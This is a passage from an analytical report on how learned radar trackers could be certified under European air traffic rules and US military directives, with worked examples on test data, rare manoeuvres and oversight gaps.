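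Network parameters have no correct values to check them against, even if a developer treats them as configuration data. They differ in this way from the radar positions that a conventional tracker reads from a file, which an engineer can check against a survey.

The parts of a hybrid tracker that are not learned can still follow the old process. If the tracker learns only the filter gain, developers can trace the motion model, the gate, the deletion rule and any limits on the gain. Only the network needs a new kind of evidence, which is a practical reason to keep it small.

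### What regulators propose instead

EASA calls its replacement learning assurance. It shifts much of the scrutiny from individual lines of code to the data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished model. The agency's concept paper on machine learning, in its second issue of March 2024, is guidance and not binding law. Its main duties for a tracker are:

- define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is meant to work
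- show that the training and test data cover that domain
- show that performance carries over to new data from the domain
- monitor the model in use
- match human oversight to the level of automation

EASA began turning this guidance into rules with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It opened a three-month consultation on requirements for AI assistance and for teams of humans and AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). The proposal is general, and a second one, planned for 2026, would apply it to each field of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those affected. The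 duty to define an operational design domain would apply to trackers through the second proposal.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply only indirectly to an air traffic tracker. Article 108 amends European aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EASA presents its proposal as the response to them, so a developer would deal with aviation authorities and aviation rules.

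Industry is writing a more detailed process in a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE have worked on it since 2019, and it was still a draft in 2025. The first edition is meant for models that developers train in advance and then freeze, so it would not cover a tracker that retrains itself in use.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap favours a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk uses. It is a work plan and sets no standard that a tracker must meet.

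### A learned tracker for one airport

A hypothetical hybrid tracker serves approach control, which guides aircraft in and out of an airport. The airspace reaches 15,000 feet, controllers keep aircraft three miles apart, and the radar updates every four seconds. The airport handles 500 flights a day, and each spends about 15 minutes in the airspace. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

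The developer defines the domain as aircraft with working transponders that fly at up to 160 m/s, turn at up to 3 degrees per second and climb or descend at up to 3,000 feet per minute. At least two sensors must cover the aircraft, and GPS must be free of interference. Nearly all of the airport's traffic falls within this domain.

Showing that the data cover this domain is harder than defining it. Six conditions with five ranges each make 15,625 combinations. A year's traffic is 182,500 flights, an average of about 12 per combination, but most flights fall into a few common combinations and many others have none. The developer can fill the gaps with simulated flights, but the data then no longer resemble real traffic. The developer therefore needs one test set that matches everyday traffic and another that covers the edges of the domain.

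EASA's concept paper also asks for a quantified bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data. A standard textbook bound for a network described by b bits, tested on the n independent flights it was trained on, is

$$p \le \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where p is the true rate of track loss, p̂ is the rate in the training flights and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 25,000 parameters of 32 bits each, b is 800,000. To guarantee that the true loss rate is at most one percentage point above the rate in training, the developer would need about 2.8 billion flights, or 15,000 years of the airport's traffic.

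Tighter bounds exist, but testing on flights the developer never used is much simpler. The term with b then disappears, and testing on 36,500 flights, a fifth of a year's traffic, reduces the margin to about 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The result still assumes that future flights resemble the recorded ones.

### An emergency descent

If an airliner loses cabin pressure, its pilots may descend at 6,000 feet per minute, twice the domain's limit. Suppose this happens in the approach airspace on one flight in 50,000. The 36,000 intervals for the compliance test would come from about 200 flights, so they would have a 0.4% chance of including such a descent. A full year of flights would include three or four. Each descent would pass from 15,000 to 10,000 feet in 50 seconds, providing only about a dozen radar updates.

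By the 3/n rule described earlier, the developer would need 300 such descents without a loss to show that the tracker loses fewer than 1%. This airport would take 82 years to record that many. A hundred similar airports could do it in less than ten months, but only if they all ran the same trained model and their sensors behaved alike. If each site needs its own retraining, the records are much harder to pool.

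A tracker can avoid some of the danger by passing on the altitude that an aircraft reports instead of estimating it with a network. Suppose an aircraft descends at 6,000 feet per minute, but the network never predicts a descent faster than 3,000 feet per minute. With updates every four seconds, each prediction adds 200 feet of error. If the tracker corrects 40% of the error at each update, the lag grows to 500 feet just before each correction, which is half the usual vertical separation. Using the reported altitude prevents the network from adding this lag, but delay still matters because the aircraft descends 300 feet in three seconds.

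The pilots may also set an emergency code on the transponder. Under the specification, the code should reach the controller's screen within 7.5 seconds for three-mile separation, and conventional software can do that too.

### A military jet crossing the airspace

A jet at 200 m/s is outside the domain even before it turns. If it then makes a 4 g turn, a straight-line prediction is off by about 310 m after four seconds, 1.2 km after eight and 2.4 km after twelve. The eight-second error exceeds the 555 m threshold for a large error, and the twelve-second error is large enough for the report to count as false.

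The developer can't simply exclude the jet, because controllers still have to keep airliners away from it. The tracker must detect that the jet is outside its domain and switch to a conventional filter. The jet's speed can trigger the switch early. A slower jet might trigger it only by turning, and the tracker would need two or three plots to measure the turn. The error could be large by then.

Military aircraft may also fly with their transponders off. The main performance limits apply to cooperative aircraft, and Alford notes that the specification covers other aircraft only in an annex on the performance of older systems. If the air force agreed that its jets would keep their transponders on and avoid hard turns in this airspace, that might reduce the risk more than extra training data would.

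Conventional trackers get approval without 300 recorded emergency descents, and it would be unfair to demand perfect evidence only from the network. But engineers can examine a conventional filter's equations for a descent at 6,000 feet per minute without recordings at that rate, whereas a network may fail outside its training range, as the one tested on the fast boat did.

### After approval

Alford says that control centres must repeat the compliance assessment periodically and after any change that may affect performance. Retraining a network would be such a change. Airways New Zealand already produces an automatic report every day.

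Researchers have also developed monitoring that could help find the cause of a decline in tracking performance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* describes a system that scores both the tracker and its sensors and alerts technical staff when the scores are inconsistent. If the sensors stay accurate while the tracks get worse, the tracker is the likely cause. The monitoring could reveal a gradual decline after a change in traffic or equipment. Scores from recorded periods would arrive too late to help with a single turning jet, so a faster run-time monitor is needed for that case.

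Human oversight is harder to apply to a tracker. EASA's scheme divides AI into three levels: assistance to a human, teamwork between human and AI, and advanced automation. EASA's slides assign objectives by level, so more automation brings more duties. A learned tracker would probably belong to the first level, because the controller still makes every decision. Yet the controller may have no other view of the aircraft, so a wrong track can be harder to notice than bad advice. The level of AI is therefore a poor guide to the harm a tracker could do, and the safety assessment has to judge that harm separately.

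Controllers can increase the separation from three miles to five if a monitor warns them. When one aircraft is following another and flying 20 m/s slower, adding the two miles takes about three minutes. The warning therefore has to come while the tracks are still good enough to keep the aircraft apart as the gap widens.

### Learned systems so far

There seems to be no public record of a control centre using a learned radar tracker to separate aircraft. In the closest trial, at Heathrow in 2019, NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, tested an AI system that tracked landing aircraft on video rather than radar and detected when they had left the runway. The trial was non-operational, so controllers did not use the system to direct aircraft, and it did not have to meet the standard for doing so.

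Pepper and colleagues, at NATS and the Alan Turing Institute, developed their model to predict climbs and descents for a digital twin, a computer copy of en-route airspace. When they fitted simple linear models to simulated descents at lower altitudes, the typical altitude error was 376 feet for a Falcon 2000 business jet but 1,520 feet for a PC-12 turboprop, whose simulated thrust changes abruptly during the descent. A model with a low average error may still be inaccurate for one type of aircraft, so a developer should report results for each type.

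A developer could gather similar evidence for a learned tracker by running it on live data beside the approved tracker, with its output hidden from controllers. A year of this at the imaginary airport would test it on 182,500 flights without putting any at risk. The developer would learn how it handles ordinary traffic, local sensors and common faults, but would still have only three or four emergency descents to examine.

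## What do armed forces require, and who checks?

Different rules would apply if an air defence unit bought the tracker from the airport example. Rules on autonomous weapons depend on who selects and engages the target. A tracker supplies the positions and labels used to select targets but does not select or engage them itself, so whether the rules cover it depends on what it is connected to.

### Is a tracker part of a weapon?

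The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may still track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and time the shot. The directive covers only weapon systems.

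The same trained network could therefore fall under four sets of duties.

| Where the tracker works | Likely category | Directive's testing duties | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion software that only supplies an air picture | Not a weapon system | No | No |
| A missile battery that needs approval for each shot | Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| A ship that fires automatically at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous weapon, exempt from review | Yes | No |
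| A drone that searches for targets and attacks them by itself | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the least certain. The Defense Innovation Unit wants missile-threat software that would send alerts straight to automated command and control, but the directive does not specify how close such a link must be before the software counts as part of a weapon.

The exemption in the third row covers weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must be able to stop the engagement, and the weapon may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Commanders have reason to want this exemption, because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. But it removes the extra review for weapons whose operators have the least time to catch a bad track. It may also cover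 weapons that fire at crewed aircraft, since the Pentagon's dictionary has long counted aircraft as materiel.

Where a review is required, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. A working group supports the officials, and all its members must be government employees or serving military personnel.

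The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons. It also does not require a "human in the loop", and neither did the previous version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out.

### Realistic tests without a pass mark

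The directive requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers, including those exempt from review, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. It lists jamming, decoys, software errors and unanticipated situations among the possible causes of failure. The display must also give operators clear feedback on the system's status. The Patriot at Dhahran would have had difficulty meeting that requirement, because its screen did not show that the range gate was misplaced.

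The directive sets no failure rate or other minimum threshold for risk or reliability, though the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on such thresholds. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the risk of unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". A tester who takes this to mean at most one lost track in 100 hard turns needs about 300 turns without a loss, while one who takes it to mean at most one in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

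Retraining creates another gap in oversight. A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. A developer could argue that retraining a network changes only its parameters, not its algorithm, even though the retrained network may lose targets that the old version followed. The Department of Defense also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. This is useful when enemy missiles start to fly differently, but new versions may then arrive faster than anyone can test them thoroughly.

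### The directive is under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. A new version could change any of the duties described above.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, as well as the drone or missile. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A tracker that only maintains an air picture would fall outside that definition. But they also write that under their proposal the directive would cover any agent whose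 actions can lead to a kill, which would probably include the tracker. A regulator would have to choose between the two wordings. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, but not completely rewritten.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress asked for notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, as the legal research group LawAI explains. Drafts of the 2027 act also dealt with autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of such rules in July.

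### Hidden test data

A learned tracker that Directive 3000.09 does not cover can still fall under the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI. The manual applies to any system that uses AI, even in part, whether or not the system is a weapon.

Its most useful requirement is that testers hold back an independent dataset that the developer never receives. This dataset must resemble real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include examples unlike the training data. It may be real, simulated or a mixture. For a tracker, it could include hard turns and jamming that the developer did not plan for. None of the published learned trackers described earlier has had to pass such a test.

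The independent dataset must not share any "common instance" with the training data, but the effect of this rule depends on what counts as an instance. Many learned trackers use short windows of plots. A flight with 100 plots gives 81 windows of 20 plots each, and neighbouring windows share 19 plots. If testers treated each window as an instance, they could put one in the training set and its neighbour in the test set without breaking the rule. They would need to separate whole flights, and preferably whole exercises, to learn how the tracker handles something new.

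The manual notes that training the same network twice on the same data can produce two different models. It requires testers to record when and how often a model is retrained, and to watch for changes in the data the model receives. They must also support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance drops. A conventional tracker running in reserve would fit that description. For rare and dangerous conditions, the manual relies on simulation, which again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate.

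The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test methods for it mature. It covers most trackers in this field because they learn from examples with known answers. A developer who switched to reinforcement learning would face fewer written test requirements, even though the system would be less familiar.

Developers and programme offices run their own developmental tests before operational tests begin. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports that work. On its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for the guidebook says that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components are challenging to test comprehensively.

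### A smaller test office

Each US military service has its own agency for operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their testing, approves the test plans of major programmes, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The director is the nearest thing the Pentagon has to an independent checker of a tracker. He or she is a Pentagon official but does not run the programmes under test.

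In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save about $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Critics in Congress feared that faulty weapons would reach the troops.

The cut matters for learned trackers because several duties depend on the office's initiative. Under the directive, data collection after the first operational tests and further tests of each changed version take place "as directed by" the director. If a developer retrains a tracker four times a year, someone in the office has to decide each time whether the changes need a new test. With half the staff and more than 200 programmes to oversee, the office may have to rely more on the services' own judgement. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect on air defence, because most of the results that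 would show it are secret.

### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a learned tracker whether or not the tracker is part of a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess the safety, legal and ethical risks and keep evidence about them throughout the system's life. The most serious ethical risks go to senior officials or ministers. The policy is public, but it does not oblige the ministry to publish a project's assessments or test results.

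NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. It later set up a review board to turn them into a certification standard. Member states still buy and test most of their own trackers, so a national authority usually approves them for service.

NATO's standards for data links affect trackers more directly. On Link 16, each air track carries a track quality number that indicates how accurate its position should be. When two units track the same aircraft, the one with the clearly higher number generally takes over the reporting. A learned tracker that overstates its accuracy could therefore take over from an ally whose track is better. A test that checks only message format would not detect this.

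### The lawyers' review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers normally carry out this review. The protocol does not specify what evidence they need, and it does not require states to publish the result.

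The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding. Legal reviews must also cover modifications, though the directive does not specify whether each retraining counts as a modification.

It is unclear whether a tracker that is separate from a weapon counts as a "means of warfare". If the tracker is part of a weapon, lawyers have to ask whether crews can direct that weapon at a specific military target, which depends partly on the tracker's errors. They would need to know how often a track moves to the wrong aircraft, how often a label moves with it, and whether testers measured this near civilian traffic. They would learn very little from an average position error of, for example, 100 m.

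International talks have produced little that bears on tracking. A 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention. A tracker built into such a weapon could count as a component, but the draft is not binding. A US-led political declaration from 2023, also non-binding, covers military AI more broadly. It calls for tests throughout a system's life and, if the system keeps learning, for checks that its safety features have not degraded. It does not provide for inspections.

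### Who controls the code and the data?

Testers can examine the inside of a learned tracker only if the contract gives them access. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations help programme managers write this access into contracts, including access to the training data, the model's structure, its trained parameters and the settings used in training. Without it, testers could still run the tracker on their hidden flights, but they could not tell how far those flights differed from the training data. A good score might only mean that the training data contained similar turns.

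The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor would therefore need approval before installing a retrained network in a tracker, or changing its software to fix a dangerous fault. The memorandum does not require companies to hand over their training data, so the government could control a tracker without being able to find out why it failed.

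CSIS goes further and argues that the government should own the software that connects sensors and weapons, although industry should build it. Bondar and Mande worry that a company's chief executive, or an ally that distrusts a particular supplier, could otherwise limit the software's use. Ownership could also help testers, but only if it includes the data and the means to retrain the model.

Buyers also choose what a contractor has to prove. Peck reports that bidders for the missile-threat software should demonstrate significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Such a relative test is easy to run, but a tracker that lost one target in ten during hard turns would pass if the existing system lost two in ten. The measured improvement also depends on how well the older system was tuned, as IMMNet's results showed.

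Armed forces have good reasons to keep test results secret. If an enemy learned that a certain dive makes the tracker lose a missile, its missiles would soon fly that dive. But the Pentagon says little even about its procedures. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking how it was carrying out reviews under the new directive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews and the weapons involved. The public therefore cannot find out whether an air defence system went through senior review, received a waiver or was exempt, although disclosing this would not help a missile evade the system.

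### The argument over speed

Hegseth argued for speed in January 2026, when he announced an overhaul of the Pentagon's technology programmes. He said the Pentagon was done "running a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*). NSPM-11 similarly criticises "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for rigorous tests.

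The pressure is strongest in defence against drones. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected memo followed in November, aimed at the long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

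Bondar and Mande make the argument more carefully. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. They want American forces to experiment with the software in their own exercises and systematically evaluate where it fails. These exercises would also produce the recordings of hard flying that learned trackers lack.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, argues for delay on grounds of military risk. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the dangers to American troops. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by withdrawing access to bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". He also asked about AI targeting recommendations,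 which makes his questions more relevant to trackers than a debate about weapons alone would be. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the existing directive inadequate to address the ethical, legal and security risks.

Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles a month at a city, and the old tracker loses five of them while a new one loses two. Keeping the old tracker in use for three more months of tests would mean 15 lost missiles instead of six. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the new tracker has a hidden fault that makes it lose 20 a month, and that crews would take a month to notice and switch back. Fielding it immediately would still lead to an average of only 8.4 lost missiles over the three months.

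The advantage disappears in peacetime, when there are no missiles to track and friendly aircraft still fly every day. It also disappears if the hidden fault makes friendly aircraft look like missiles, since a single mistake could kill a crew or destroy an airliner. The case for speed is therefore strongest for a unit under attack with little friendly traffic nearby and a working fallback. A unit not ready to rely on the new tracker could run it in the background, as a control centre could.

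### The same tracker under civil and military rules

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. If a control centre used the same software to separate airliners, civil aviation rules would apply to that use. The table compares European civil aviation rules with American military rules.

| | European air traffic control | US air defence |
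|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Numerical limits on gaps, position errors and false reports; proposed duties on training data | Realistic tests, hidden test data and unfamiliar inputs, but no public pass mark |
| Independence of the checker | An aviation authority separate from the control centre | Service test agencies and the Pentagon's test office; three senior officials for some weapons |
| Publication | Public requirements; many compliance reports stay private; public accident reports | Public rules; most test results stay secret |
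| Duty to report failures | Mandatory reports to the authority, normally within 72 hours | Internal reports; some information for Congress |

The military test manual is stricter about test data. It requires hidden data and examples unlike the training set, whereas a control centre can demonstrate compliance using 50 hours of ordinary traffic. The civil system is stronger on numerical limits and outside checks.

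The duty to report failures may matter most for a learned tracker, because its rare faults are hard to find in advance. Suppose 20 sites run the same network, and each has one unexplained track loss a year. Staff at a single site would probably treat their case as a curiosity, but an authority with all 20 reports could notice that every aircraft was making the same kind of turn when its track was lost. An armed force could get much of the same benefit by collecting such reports in secret, provided it gave crews the findings in a more usable form than the Army's vague warning before Dhahran.
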